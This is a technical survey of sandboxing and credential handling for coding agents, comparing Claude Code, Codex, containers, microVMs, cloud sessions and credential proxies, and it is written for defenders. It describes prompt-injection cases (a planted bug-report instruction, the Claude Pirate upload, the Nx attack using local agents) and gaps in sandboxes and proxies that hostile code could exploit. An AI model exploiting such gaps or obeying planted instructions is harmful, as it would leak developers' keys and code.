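Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's own tools for reading and editing files run directly on the laptop, as do MCP servers and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, such as before it uses a tool). The file tools follow permission rules instead. This can mislead a developer who tries to protect her keys, because a sandbox rule against reading `~/.ssh` stops shell commands, but Claude's file-reading tool could still open the folder. A permission rule against reading the folder applies to both shell commands and the file-reading tool.

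For fully unattended work, Anthropic considers the shell sandbox insufficient on its own and recommends sandboxing the whole Claude Code process, including file tools, MCP servers and hooks. Its sandbox runtime, a research preview, does this with the same Seatbelt and bubblewrap features. This sandbox has to allow slightly more access because the agent must contact its model and write to its own settings folder, which brings its own risks. Codex's permission profiles have a gap similar to the shell sandbox's, since they govern local commands but not MCP servers, connectors to other apps, or control of the browser or screen.

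The products also differ in what they do when the sandbox can't start. By default, Claude Code displays a warning and runs commands without a sandbox, for instance when bubblewrap is missing. This is the reverse of a fail-safe default, and a developer who overlooks the warning may wrongly believe she is protected. Administrators can make Claude Code refuse to start instead. On macOS, Codex refuses to run a command if Seatbelt can't enforce the chosen policy. On Linux, it warns the user and tries a bundled substitute if bubblewrap is missing, and it refuses some policies it can't enforce.

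### Containers, gVisor and local microVMs

Stronger forms of isolation put the whole agent in an environment with its own files and tools. A container does this with the same kind of namespaces that bubblewrap uses, plus a packaged file system. Its programs still send their system calls straight to the host's kernel, so its strength depends largely on configuration. Anthropic's example configuration removes administrative powers, makes the container's own files read-only and cuts off the network, except for a socket to a proxy on the host. A carelessly configured container may protect very little. If a developer mounts `~/.ssh` or Docker's control socket in it, the agent may be able to read her SSH keys or control Docker on the host.

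Both companies publish example "dev containers", which let a developer work in an editor on her laptop while the agent and the project's tools run in a container. OpenAI recommends turning off Codex's sandbox inside the container only for trusted repositories, since without that sandbox a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including Codex's login credentials.

gVisor adds a layer between the container and the kernel. It intercepts system calls and handles most of them in its own code, which runs as an ordinary program. Hostile code must first find a flaw in gVisor, and even then has only limited access to the real kernel. The price is speed, especially for work that opens and closes many files.

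A microVM uses the processor's virtualisation features to isolate its kernel from the host's. An attacker who compromises the microVM's kernel still has to defeat the software that runs the virtual machine. Anthropic cautions that virtual machines are not automatically safer than gVisor, because that software can have flaws too. Prasakis likewise leaves open how a microVM compares with Seatbelt, because the answer depends on the attack.

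Docker Sandboxes is a commercial example that runs locally. According to Docker, it uses each platform's built-in virtualisation system, which is Hypervisor.framework on macOS, Windows Hypervisor Platform on Windows and KVM on Linux. Every sandbox has its own copy of the Docker engine. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* presents this as the main advantage for coding agents, which often need to build and start containers. They can do so without touching the laptop's engine, so Docker Sandboxes doesn't need the exception that Claude Code's shell sandbox makes for Docker.

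Docker's *Isolation layers* describes two main ways to give the agent a project. With a direct mount, the agent edits the developer's actual files, and its changes appear on the laptop immediately. In clone mode, the agent works on a private copy, and the developer fetches the results through Git. Clone mode protects the original files from changes, but the whole folder is still readable inside the sandbox, including `.env` files that Git ignores. By default, Docker also forwards the developer's SSH agent, the program that holds her unlocked keys. The keys stay on the laptop, but any process in the sandbox can use them through that program to log in to a server or sign data, so an attacker may not need to copy them to misuse them during the session.

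Prasakis gave convenience more weight in SideKernel, his Apple-only microVM, partly because fewer than 40 per cent of the agent users he surveyed ran a sandbox. SideKernel automatically mounts the current folder and makes any port that opens inside the sandbox available on the laptop. A switch blocks all outside traffic except the connection to Anthropic's model. Users can't yet add other addresses to that exception, so a developer who needs a package registry has to restore full internet access.

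The options leave different things exposed:

| Option | Separate kernel | What it leaves exposed or uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's shell sandbox | No | File tools, MCP servers and hooks; most files readable by default |
| Codex's local sandbox | No | MCP servers, connectors and approved escalations; most files readable by default |
| Sandbox runtime around the whole agent | No | The host's kernel; any folder or domain the user allows |
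| Container | No | The host's kernel; mounted folders and sockets |
| gVisor | Partly, through its own system-call layer | Mounted folders; any domain the user allows |
| Docker Sandboxes | Yes | The mounted project; the forwarded SSH agent; local MCP servers, which run on the host |
| SideKernel | Yes | The mounted project; ports opened on the laptop; all outside addresses unless the user cuts them off |

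### The controls that NVIDIA's red team wants

NVIDIA's red team considers three controls mandatory against prompt injection:

- Block network connections except to known-good destinations, which stops data theft and remote control of the machine.
- Block writes outside the project folder, where a changed startup file or program could run later without the sandbox.
- Block the agent from changing configuration files anywhere, including inside the project, since hooks and MCP settings often start programs outside the sandbox.

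It recommends six more:

- Prevent reads outside the project folder.
- Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts, under a separate user account where possible.
- Use virtualisation to give the sandbox its own kernel.
- Require a new approval each time an action would break the limits.
- Supply secrets by injection, so that they never reach the agent.
- Manage the sandbox's lifetime so that code and secrets do not build up in it.

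By default, Claude Code's shell sandbox restricts where commands can write but lets them read the rest of the disk. Once the developer allows a domain, it stays allowed, although the red team says that allowing something once and then running it many times "is not an adequate control".

The red team ranks limits on reading below limits on writing and network access. This makes sense if the network control works, because an attacker gains little from a command that can read a key but can't send it anywhere. But if the allowlist includes GitHub, a command could send the key out that way, so a company with such a list should treat the limit on reading as mandatory too.

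The red team proposes applying the controls in four tiers. First, administrators list critical files that the agent can never access, even if a user approves the request. Second, the agent may read and write freely in the project, except for configuration files. Third, the agent gets specific exceptions, such as permission to read one SSH key for GitLab. Fourth, the sandbox blocks everything else unless the user approves it case by case. The SSH key is an odd example, because the team's own advice would keep such a secret away from the agent.

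### Many agents have no such limit

Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of July 2026 versions of eleven agents and found that operating-system isolation is far from universal. Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's source, so they used a copy in circulation.

| Isolation | Agents |
|---|---|
| Own sandbox for macOS, Linux and Windows | Codex, Gemini CLI |
| Containers or remote workspaces | OpenHands |
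| Available if the user chooses it | Claude Code, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes, Pi |
| None | Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw |

Claude Code's place in the third row matters because the commands that auto mode's classifier allows run unconfined unless the developer turns on the sandbox.

Hermes and OpenCode each have more than half a million lines of code, so the omission is not simply a sign of a small project. Their developers put the effort into checking commands instead. OpenCode analyses the structure of each shell command, allows most actions inside the project, and asks the user before the agent reads a `.env` file or leaves the project folder. When Hermes runs commands on the laptop itself, it refuses a short list of catastrophic ones, such as erasing the disk, even if the user has turned off approvals. Both tools check commands before they run, so their checks share the weakness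 that NVIDIA describes.

Pi's developers defend their choice by arguing that a partial sandbox inside the agent "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". The argument applies well to Claude Code's shell sandbox, which a developer could reasonably assume also covers the file tools and hooks. But it supports enclosing the whole agent, which Pi leaves to the user. Pi's optional extensions can run commands through Anthropic's sandbox runtime or a small virtual machine. Without them, its built-in tools run with the developer's full permissions and don't ask for approval.

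## The view that agents belong on separate machines

A sandbox on a laptop has to keep hostile code away from keys on the same disk, and one careless exception to its rules can expose them. Supporters of separate machines therefore prefer to run the agent on a machine that has never held those keys.

Running agents remotely also has practical advantages. A remote agent keeps working after the developer closes her laptop, and she can run several at once without their changes conflicting.

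### The comparison with software builds

Edera's *Your Laptop Is Not a Build System* argues that agents should move off developers' laptops, as software builds did. Edera sells microVM isolation for agents, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. Developers once compiled release versions on their own laptops. Edera says that attacks such as those on SolarWinds and Codecov persuaded the industry to move this work to controlled pipelines, and that the industry documented the practice in a framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Reviewing the source code does not make a program safe if an attacker has tampered with the machine that compiles it. A pipeline therefore creates a fresh environment for each build, keeps unrelated credentials out of it and destroys it afterwards.

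Edera wants the same for agents, with access to one repository, narrow credentials, a restricted network, a clean start and central logs. It reasons that anything that influences an agent can influence the product, because the agent writes code that will ship.

The comparison works well for leftover files and unrelated credentials, which don't belong in a build or in an agent's environment. It fits the main danger less well, because SLSA protects the product from the machine that builds it, while a company isolates an agent mostly to protect the machine and the keys on it. Edera also overstates its case when it describes the laptop as producing production code outside the pipeline's protections. If a company has a pipeline, the code an agent writes still has to go through it before release. It is also harder to decide what to leave out of an agent's environment, because an agent chooses its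 commands as it works, while a build can declare its inputs in advance.

Edera answers the objection that remote work is slower by arguing that the model already runs in its provider's data centre, so moving the rest adds little delay. That is plausible for each command, but a fresh machine also needs the code, the tools and a warm cache before work can start. Edera considers local sandboxes a step forward but says they still leave the developer's credentials and personal data on the machine. It would accept an agent on a local machine if the container had strong enough isolation, so its position is closer to that of the divided laptop's supporters than the title of its piece suggests.

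Coder (2026), which sells remote development environments, argues that the risks of prompt injection and stolen code on laptops are too high for regulated companies. Stripe, a payments company with no isolation product to sell, reached a similar conclusion. Its engineers found it hard to give a local agent the full power of a developer's shell and still constrain it properly.

### Laptop pools

"Laptop pool" is not a standard term. Administrators usually control the agents in a pool through device management software, which lets a company install programs and change settings on all its computers.

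OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes two kinds of central setting for Codex. Managed defaults are starting values, which a developer can change during a session and which return at the next launch. Requirements are limits that she cannot override. If she asks for full access and the company allows only sandboxed modes, Codex falls back to a permitted mode and tells her. Administrators can also:

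- forbid Codex from reading particular files or folders, such as `~/.ssh`
- require a prompt before certain commands, or ban them
- restrict MCP servers to an approved list
- turn off control of the browser or the screen

These limits have gaps. On native Windows, for instance, a managed ban on reading `~/.ssh` applies to Codex's file tools but not to the shell commands Codex runs.

A company can deliver Codex requirements from OpenAI's servers, through device management on a Mac, or in a system file. Delivery from OpenAI's servers is the easiest to administer, but in June 2026 Codex started without that policy if it had no valid saved copy and couldn't download one. This is another exception to fail-safe defaults. Codex combines requirements from all three sources, so a company can guard against a failed download by also putting its most important limits on the laptops.

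An administrator can set different policies for different groups, such as letting most developers use the ordinary sandbox while limiting contractors to read-only access. If someone belongs to two groups, Codex applies only the first matching policy, even if the second covers settings that the first omits. If a company puts its sandbox rule in one policy and its approval rule in the other, Codex will enforce only one of them for that person.

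Policies can also depend on the machine. In OpenAI's example, the agent can only read files on laptops but can edit them on remote development machines. Codex identifies the machine by its host name, which OpenAI warns does not prove a device's identity.

OpenAI (2026) described in May how it applies such controls to its own staff. The compulsory sandbox can be read-only or allow edits. The published configuration makes the whole `~/development` folder writable, which is convenient for someone with several projects there, but an agent working on one project could change the others.

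OpenAI allows network access to expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Its example allows OpenAI's own domains and Microsoft's login service, and blocks Pastebin, a site where anyone can post text. Web searches use OpenAI's stored index instead of live pages. The example also turns on access to services running on the laptop, a setting that OpenAI tells customers to use only if they intend to allow access to local and private addresses.

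Staff have to log in to Codex through ChatGPT, and only to the company's workspace, because a personal account would take their activity outside the company's controls and logs. Codex keeps its login credentials in the operating system's protected store, not in a plain file.

Under OpenAI's rules for commands, an agent on a managed laptop can still act with much of the developer's authority. The rules let some common commands run outside the sandbox without approval, including those for listing pull requests and inspecting Kubernetes clusters. The published rule allows any command beginning with `kubectl get`. This includes harmless status checks, but also reading passwords stored in the cluster if the developer's account has permission to see them.

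The Codex logs record prompts, approval decisions, tool results, and connections that the network proxy allowed or blocked. When OpenAI's security software flags something odd on a computer, it can usually show which process ran, but not what the user had asked for. An AI triage agent therefore reads the logs and passes its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the event was expected, a harmless mistake, or a real problem. OpenAI records the full text of its own staff's prompts but advises customers not to do so unless their policies allow it, because prompts can contain source code and other sensitive data.

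Managed settings apply only to the program that reads them. Anthropic notes that the shell sandbox is the only isolation Claude Code enforces itself. A company can put a recommended container in every repository, but Claude Code doesn't make developers use it. To require the container, the company has to use device management to stop developers from installing the agent outside it.

### Cloud workstations

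A cloud workstation keeps a developer's files, tools and unfinished changes from one day to the next, along with anything malicious hidden on it.

A developer's credentials may also follow her to the separate machine. Coder's *Manage secrets, spend, and sessions in 2.36* announces a feature that stores her secrets once and injects them into every workspace she uses, as environment variables or files. This saves her from copying `.env` files around, but an agent in any of those workspaces may be able to read all of her secrets, which brings back much of the problem that moving off the laptop was supposed to solve.

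If the machine has a cloud identity, programs on it get that identity's credentials from a local address called the metadata endpoint. Anthropic tells companies that host its agents to give this identity very few permissions and to block the endpoint from inside the agent's container. Rules for the surrounding network do not block requests to the endpoint, because those requests never reach that network.

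A large part of a workstation's appeal is that it can usually reach the company's internal services. Coder complains that OpenAI's hosted environments cannot connect to internal company networks, whereas its own product runs on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI evidently saw the same demand, because in June 2026 it announced that it would acquire Ona, whose persistent environments let agents work for hours or days inside a customer's own cloud. Access to internal services also lets a hijacked agent try databases and tools that an outsider could not contact, so the agent's network limits have to cover internal addresses as well as the internet.

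Stripe's *Minions*, a pair of posts named after the company's unattended coding agents, describes one way to set those limits. An engineer gives a minion a task, often in a chat message, and gets back a pull request. InfoQ (2026) reported in March that minions were producing more than a thousand pull requests a week. Stripe's second post reports that over 1,300 are merged each week, all reviewed by people and containing no human-written code.

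Each minion runs on a "devbox", a virtual server hosted by Amazon that holds Stripe's source code and runs the services under development. According to the second part of Stripe's *Minions*, devboxes are part of the company's testing environment and cannot access real user data, production services, or arbitrary outside addresses. Stripe therefore lets minions run with full permissions and no approval prompts.

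Stripe built devboxes for its human engineers before coding agents existed, and people there already write most of their code on them. Many engineers use a new devbox for each task and may have half a dozen open, so a devbox is somewhere between a cloud workstation and a remote sandbox. Stripe keeps a pool of machines ready, with its very large repositories already copied and its caches warm, so an engineer can start work on one within about ten seconds. Edera promises little added delay, which would be hard to achieve at Stripe's size without this preparation.

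Stripe slightly overstates the isolation of its minions when it says that their mistakes stay within one devbox. Minions can also use a central server called Toolshed, which offers nearly 500 tools for internal systems and outside services. By default, a minion gets a small selection, enough to look up things like internal documents and tickets, and its engineer can add more. A separate control framework blocks destructive uses of these tools. A minion's code also goes to Stripe's test servers before anyone has reviewed it. Safety therefore depends on Toolshed's limits and on what the test servers can access, as well as on the devbox.

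### A Codex cloud task

OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes how remote sandboxes worked in Codex's cloud service in June 2026. Suppose the developer with the bug report pastes it into a Codex task instead of running an agent on her laptop.

Codex first creates a container and checks out the branch she has chosen. A setup script then installs the project's dependencies. The script has full internet access and can read any secrets configured for the environment, such as a token for the company's private package registry. When the script finishes, Codex removes the secrets and, by default, cuts off the internet. The agent starts only after these steps. It reads the report, edits the code and runs the tests. At the end it shows her the changed lines, and she can open a pull request.

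By the time the model reads the stranger's text, the registry token is gone and the model's commands cannot reach the internet. A planted instruction could still lead the agent to write a flaw into the product, but an attacker would find it very hard to steal anything.

The protection against a malicious package is much weaker. Installation scripts run during setup, when both the secrets and the internet connection are available, so the package's author gets the combination that the design keeps from the author of the bug report. A company should give the setup script only narrow credentials, such as a token that can download packages but not publish them. It should also make sure the script doesn't save a token to a file, because removing the original secret doesn't remove the copy.

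The fix may also need a library that the setup script did not install. The agent cannot download it while offline, so the developer has to add it to the script and try again, or allow some internet access. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* advises customers who allow access to permit only the domains and types of request that the task needs.

Some tasks need a key while the agent works, for instance to test code that calls an outside service. Codex also offers ordinary environment variables, which last for the whole task and can be read by the agent. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a user considers having the setup script copy protected secrets into the agent's environment, but concludes that this would be a harder way to do what ordinary environment variables already do. Another participant refuses to give a model any secret and instead puts it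 inside a tool that makes the request for the agent.

Codex can save the container's state after setup and reuse it for up to 12 hours. On business plans, everyone with access to the environment shares that saved copy, so a malicious package installed during setup could turn up in colleagues' tasks until the copy expires or someone resets it.

### A Claude Code cloud session

Claude Code's cloud sessions handle secrets in nearly the opposite order. Anthropic gives each session a fresh virtual machine with a new clone of the repository. A setup script runs before Claude Code starts and before the environment's configured variables and secrets are available. An installation script that runs during setup can't read any keys unless somebody wrote them into the setup script or the repository.

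Once Claude Code starts, its commands can read the environment variables and use "network secrets" through a credential proxy. A malicious package that the agent installs during the session could therefore make authenticated requests with those secrets, although it could not copy them.

| | Codex cloud task | Claude Code cloud session |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Container | Virtual machine |
| Keys available during setup | Configured secrets and environment variables | None from the environment's settings |
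| Keys available to the agent | Environment variables | Environment variables to read; network secrets to use |
| Internet during setup | Full access | The environment's network setting |
| Internet for the agent, by default | None | A list of allowed domains |
| Reuse of the installed setup | Up to 12 hours | About seven days |

The default list of domains lets Claude install a missing library during a task, which Codex cannot do offline. But the list is long. Besides package registries and code hosts, it includes every address under `amazonaws.com` and `googleapis.com`, where Amazon and Google run storage services that anyone can rent, including a thief who wants somewhere to hold stolen code. A company with sensitive source code would do better to replace the default list with the few domains it needs.

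According to Anthropic, a session that a developer starts from her terminal normally clones what she has pushed to GitHub, not the files on her laptop. If the repository has no remote copy, or Anthropic's GitHub app is not installed on it, Claude Code uploads the local repository, including the history of every branch if size allows. On macOS and Linux, it leaves out uncommitted changes to files with names such as `.env` or `id_rsa`. On native Windows, it uploads changes to tracked files whatever their names. In either case, a key that someone committed and later deleted may still be in the history.

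Some settings on a company's laptops do not carry over to cloud sessions. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* explained in July 2026 that rules delivered to a developer's device don't apply in a cloud session, because the session runs on Anthropic's machine, but rules delivered from Anthropic's servers do. A company that enforces its policy only through device management would therefore have less control over agents in the cloud than over those on its laptops.

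After a few minutes without activity, the virtual machine pauses with its files saved. If Anthropic later reclaims it, reopening the session restores the conversation on a new machine, but not the commands that were running.

With an optional feature called auto-fix, Claude can watch a pull request after opening it, push corrections when tests fail and answer reviewers' comments. The answers appear under the developer's GitHub username, labeled as Claude's. Some companies use tools that deploy infrastructure when a particular comment appears, and a reply from Claude could trigger a deployment. Anthropic suggests leaving auto-fix off in repositories with such tools, since isolating the virtual machine doesn't prevent these deployments.

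GitHub, by contrast, lets customers give keys to its Copilot cloud agent, which works in an environment built on GitHub Actions, the company's automation service. *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* describes passing secrets to the agent so that it can reach private resources or configure MCP servers. GitHub created a separate category for agents' secrets because customers found it painful to set them up one repository at a time. Passing secrets to the agent meets the need that the forum user described, but it puts keys in the same environment where the agent reads text from strangers.

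### When the company hosts the sandbox

Some companies want disposable sandboxes on their own infrastructure. Anthropic opened this option to business customers as a public beta in August 2026. Its *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* gives three reasons early customers chose it: access to internal services, the freedom to install their own tools, and rules that require source code to stay on machines they control. But Anthropic thinks most teams are better off with its hosted machines, because a self-hosting company has to build and run the system itself.

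The company installs a program called a runner on its own machines. The runner fetches work from Anthropic's servers, clones the repository and starts Claude Code. All connections begin inside the company's network, so the company doesn't need to allow inbound connections from Anthropic.

Responsibility for isolation then passes to the company. Anthropic's *Security model*, written for a related product, states the division plainly. Anthropic protects the queue of work and keeps customers separate from one another, but it does not inspect the customer's sandbox image, and the customer has to restrict outgoing connections. Claude Code's self-hosted sessions divide the work in much the same way, and Anthropic's advice to operators shows how many details they have to get right:

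- Run each session in a new container or virtual machine, and destroy it afterwards.
- Create short-lived credentials for each session, and keep broad ones out of the image.
- Block all outgoing connections except those that the sessions need.
- Keep the secret that registers new runners away from machines that run sessions, because anyone who steals it can collect other people's queued work.

Any member of the company's Anthropic organisation can start a session in any of its self-hosted environments. If the company also connects an environment to Claude's Slack integration, anyone in that Slack workspace can by default start a session there, even without a Claude account. Anthropic therefore advises operators to put on a runner's machine only data and credentials that all of these people may see. This would rule out giving a runner access to the payroll database, for example, even if its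 container were well built.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction for environments that customers connect to its agents. It warns that code written by the agent can read the key that connects the environment. The key can only connect the environment, and OpenAI tells customers to keep their more powerful keys elsewhere.

### What the provider can see

Neither self-hosting nor a sandbox on a laptop stops the agent from sending the provider whatever files it reads. In Anthropic's self-hosted arrangement, the full checkout and the build results stay on the company's machines, but prompts, responses and tool results go to Anthropic. Anthropic stores the transcript so that the developer can resume the session elsewhere. This is true even if the company sends its model requests to Amazon or Google, because the session separately reports its events to Anthropic.

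In a hosted session, Anthropic's infrastructure holds the whole clone. One way to connect GitHub also copies the developer's existing access token from her laptop to Anthropic, which stores it encrypted. Anthropic says the sessions she starts can then access any repository the token can. She can grant narrower access by instead installing Anthropic's GitHub app only on chosen repositories. A session stays connected to Anthropic even when its network access is turned off, and Anthropic acknowledges that data may leave the machine through that connection.

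Companies with strict rules on data retention may be unable to run agents in a provider's cloud. Organisations that have a zero data retention agreement with Anthropic cannot use its cloud sessions. OpenAI lists zero data retention as a feature of Codex's command-line tool and editor extension, both of which run the agent on the developer's computer. For such a company, moving the agent off the laptop to protect credentials could mean letting the provider keep more of its code.

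## Keeping credentials out of every place where the agent runs

An agent on a separate machine usually needs some keys again, because it has to push code, download private packages and call its model. On the fourth view, the agent's location matters less than the credentials it can reach there. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, compared 14 sandboxes for coding agents on behalf of Pillar Security, a security vendor. They argue that a microVM holding Amazon cloud credentials is not meaningfully safer than a container with the same credentials. Hostile code in either can read and use them without attacking the boundary with the host.

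Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found a flaw that exposed cloud credentials in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service that runs agents' code in Firecracker microVMs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, Amazon's Python toolkit built an installation command from a package name without checking the name properly, so a crafted name could run commands in the sandbox. The microVM's isolation held, but the researchers could read the temporary credentials of any cloud role that the customer had attached to the sandbox. They bypassed Amazon's first fix, and Amazon released a second. BeyondTrust recommends attaching no role if the code doesn't need Amazon's services, and one with narrow permissions if it does.

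A stolen credential can also expose data that was never on the machine. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* explains that the malicious script looked for a coding agent installed on the machine and had it search for secrets. According to @IT's *手元のAIエージェントを乗っ取る「AI遠隔操作」の手口 開発環境を守る5つの対策*, a Japanese report on Docker's analysis, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public, which exposed more secrets stored there. The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 leaked secrets from 1,079 repositories.

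Cohen and Fogel's comparison covers only the keys that both sandboxes hold. TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration* (2026) explains that an attacker who escapes a weak sandbox on a laptop also gets everything else on the laptop. Isolation is therefore still necessary after keys are removed from the sandbox if the host has keys of its own.

### One request through a credential proxy

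Suppose the agent in the bug-fix example runs in Docker Sandboxes and is ready to open its pull request. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how the request gets its credential.

The developer has configured Docker to get her GitHub token from GitHub's command-line tool on the laptop. Inside the sandbox, the agent has only a placeholder, such as `proxy-managed`. When the agent sends GitHub a request to create the pull request, the request first goes to a proxy on the laptop. The proxy checks whether it has a credential for the destination service, which header the credential belongs in, and what value to use. It then overwrites the header with the real token and forwards the request over an encrypted connection. GitHub treats this as an ordinary request from a logged-in user, and its reply returns to the agent through the proxy.

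If a malicious package searches the sandbox for this token, it finds only the placeholder, which is useless anywhere else. Anthropic also says this design lets the company store its keys in one place, restrict which addresses they work with, and log every request.

A service's reply can still reveal a secret, for instance in an error message that repeats the request. Docker's proxy checks replies for the values of secrets that a developer sets up for other services, and masks any it finds. Docker warns that this can't catch every form in which a service might return a secret.

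Overwriting the header also controls which account a request uses. A network rule that allows a provider's domain normally allows every account on it, including an attacker's. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how a planted instruction could make Claude upload a victim's data to the attacker's own Anthropic account. If the proxy replaces whatever key the request carries, the upload goes to the victim's account. This works only if the proxy removes every credential the sandbox supplied. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists a flaw from October 2026 in which Docker's proxy could forward a credential from the sandbox alongside its own.

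### Tools, decrypting proxies and repository proxies

A company can also keep the credential in a service outside the sandbox and give the agent a custom tool that calls that service. The service makes the authenticated requests, and the agent can do only what the tool offers, so a company could let it open pull requests but not delete repositories. This approach doesn't require decrypting any traffic, but someone has to write a tool for each external service, and existing programs such as package installers aren't built to use these tools.

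A decrypting proxy works with existing programs. Most web traffic is encrypted between the program and the service, so an ordinary proxy cannot add a credential to it. A decrypting proxy decrypts the request, adds the credential and encrypts the request again. It can restrict the address, the type of request and the content, but it needs the same written rules and trusted certificate as a decrypting proxy on a laptop. Some programs ignore proxy settings, as the `fetch` function built into Node.js does by default, so the company may have to redirect their traffic at the network level.

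A repository proxy handles only Git traffic, so its rules can refer to repositories and branches. Anthropic described one for its cloud sessions in *Beyond permission prompts*. Git in the sandbox logs in to the proxy with a limited credential. The proxy checks the request, for example that a push goes to the session's own branch, and then adds the real GitHub token. Someone who steals the limited credential can do only what the proxy allows.

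Codex's cloud service instead removes configured secrets before the agent starts, which is simpler but doesn't help when the agent needs a key while it works.

These designs protect only the credentials that go through them, and a credential can easily enter a sandbox another way. Docker (2026) records two examples in its release notes. Until 29 July, connecting to a sandbox over SSH sent it environment variables such as `GH_TOKEN` by default. Sessions from Anthropic's desktop app also exposed login tokens inside the sandbox until the next release, on 6 August.

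The programs that fetch the secrets need protection too. Docker can run a helper program on the laptop each time it needs a key. If the helper is in a folder that the sandbox can write to, the agent could replace it with another program, which Docker would then run on the laptop, outside the sandbox. Docker tells developers to keep such helpers, and any files they load, where the sandbox cannot change them.

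### Weaker keys and separate identities

If a credential has to enter the sandbox, or if the proxy might leak one, the potential damage depends on what the credential allows. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two specialists at the US standards agency, criticises the common practice of giving agents long-lived API keys. An API key typically gives anyone who has it access to the whole service. The post recommends several existing standards.

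OAuth 2.0 lets a user grant a program limited access without sharing her password. The resulting token can expire quickly and work with only one service. OAuth's traditional permissions are often coarse, so an extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request more specific ones. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. Another extension, Demonstrating Proof of Possession, ties a token to a cryptographic key, so a thief who copies the token but not the key can't use it.

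NIST also wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates it. When an agent uses the developer's login, the logs attribute its actions to her. With a separate identity, investigators can tell the two apart, and an administrator can cut off the agent without locking her out. One way to give agents their own identities is SPIFFE, a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to running programs. Separating the identities is hardest on a laptop, where the agent normally runs under the developer's account.

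Keychains protect keys that have to stay on the laptop. Docker Sandboxes keeps its secrets in the operating system's keychain, which controls access separately for each application. On a Linux machine without a keychain, it stores them in a file that any program running as the developer can read. Even with a keychain, a hostile program may be able to get a token by running a tool that is already logged in. For example, the command that Docker uses to fetch the GitHub token prints it for any program that runs the command as the developer.

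| Measure | What it prevents or limits | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived token | Use of a stolen token days later | Misuse before it expires |
| Narrow permissions | Access to other repositories and services | Misuse of the permitted actions |
| Proof of possession | Use of a copied token on another machine | Requests by hostile code that can use the matching key |
| Separate agent identity | Confusion between the agent's actions and the developer's | A hijacked agent acting under its own valid identity |
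| Keychain | Theft by searching ordinary files | Theft through an application that may read the key |

The measures work best together. A token that lasts ten minutes can still do great harm if it has permission to delete every repository, because a program can use it in seconds.

### NIST's unfinished work on agent identity

NIST has not yet published a standard for agents' identities. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. One of its three possible use cases is software development and deployment. The project would produce a practical guide based on a working example built in NIST's laboratories.

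Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", but they offer no answer. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle runs into the same difficulty with coding agents. Booth and colleagues also ask how an agent can prove that it is allowed to take a particular action, and how companies should issue and revoke its keys.

Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk in November, put the number of formal responses at over 600. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* gives the project's status. The centre, which is the part of NIST running the project, has published a summary of the comments and is still inviting more. (The page uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the paper says AI.)

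NIST also asked more broadly how to secure agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that companies including Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare wanted agents to have unique identities, limited permissions and access that an administrator can revoke at machine speed. Okta sells identity services, so it has a commercial interest in these measures. Respondents agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but do not fully cover agents.

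Companies can already use the main standards that NIST recommends. For now, they have to decide for themselves how to divide permissions between a developer and her agent.

### Misusing a key without reading it

The main objection to this view is that an agent can do harm with a key it can't see. As one reader commented under NIST's post, "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission."

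In the bug-fix example, suppose the stranger's report contains a planted instruction to make the company's private repository public. The agent sends the request, and the proxy adds the developer's token just as it would for a pull request. If her token allows the change, GitHub makes the source code public, even though the token never leaves the laptop. The SSH agent that Docker forwards into the sandbox has the same problem.

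Hiding the key still helps. The attacker can't copy it and can use it only until the sandbox closes. Every request has to go through the proxy, where the company can log it. But if the attacker deletes a repository or publishes a secret, the damage may be permanent, however brief the access was.

The best reply to the objection is to limit what the agent can do with the key, and where and for how long the key works. To fix the bug, the agent needs to read one repository, push to one branch and open one pull request. A token with only those permissions could not make the repository public. If the service supports such a token, using one is safer than relying on a proxy rule alone, because GitHub would refuse the request even if the proxy forwarded it by mistake. A proxy rule is still useful if the service offers only broad keys.

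These limits don't control what a permitted action contains. An agent allowed to open a pull request can include flawed code or, if the repository is public, expose private text it read elsewhere. The company still needs someone to review the change, and it should keep unrelated private data away from the agent.

### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

A flaw that Docker fixed on 30 November 2026 shows what can happen when a proxy doesn't enforce the limit on destinations. Docker Sandboxes can load third-party kits, packages that set up a sandbox and declare the credentials it needs. The developer approves those credentials and the domains that may receive them. An earlier version of Docker's *Manage credentials* states that Docker asks again if a kit requests domains she hasn't approved.

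Versions of Docker's sandbox from 0.43.0 until 0.55.0 did not reliably restrict credentials to the domains the developer had approved. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese report based on BleepingComputer's coverage, explains that Docker saved the approved domains but later checked only whether the developer had approved the service. If an update to a kit replaced GitHub's address with an attacker's, the proxy would send the developer's real token there without asking. The log would show an ordinary allowed connection and not mention that the proxy had added the token.

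Peyton Kennedy of Endor Labs, a software security company, found the flaw, which is now listed as CVE-2026-136998. It affected 13 built-in services that share the same code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and Google. PCQuest reports that the demonstration used a test Anthropic key and that the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.
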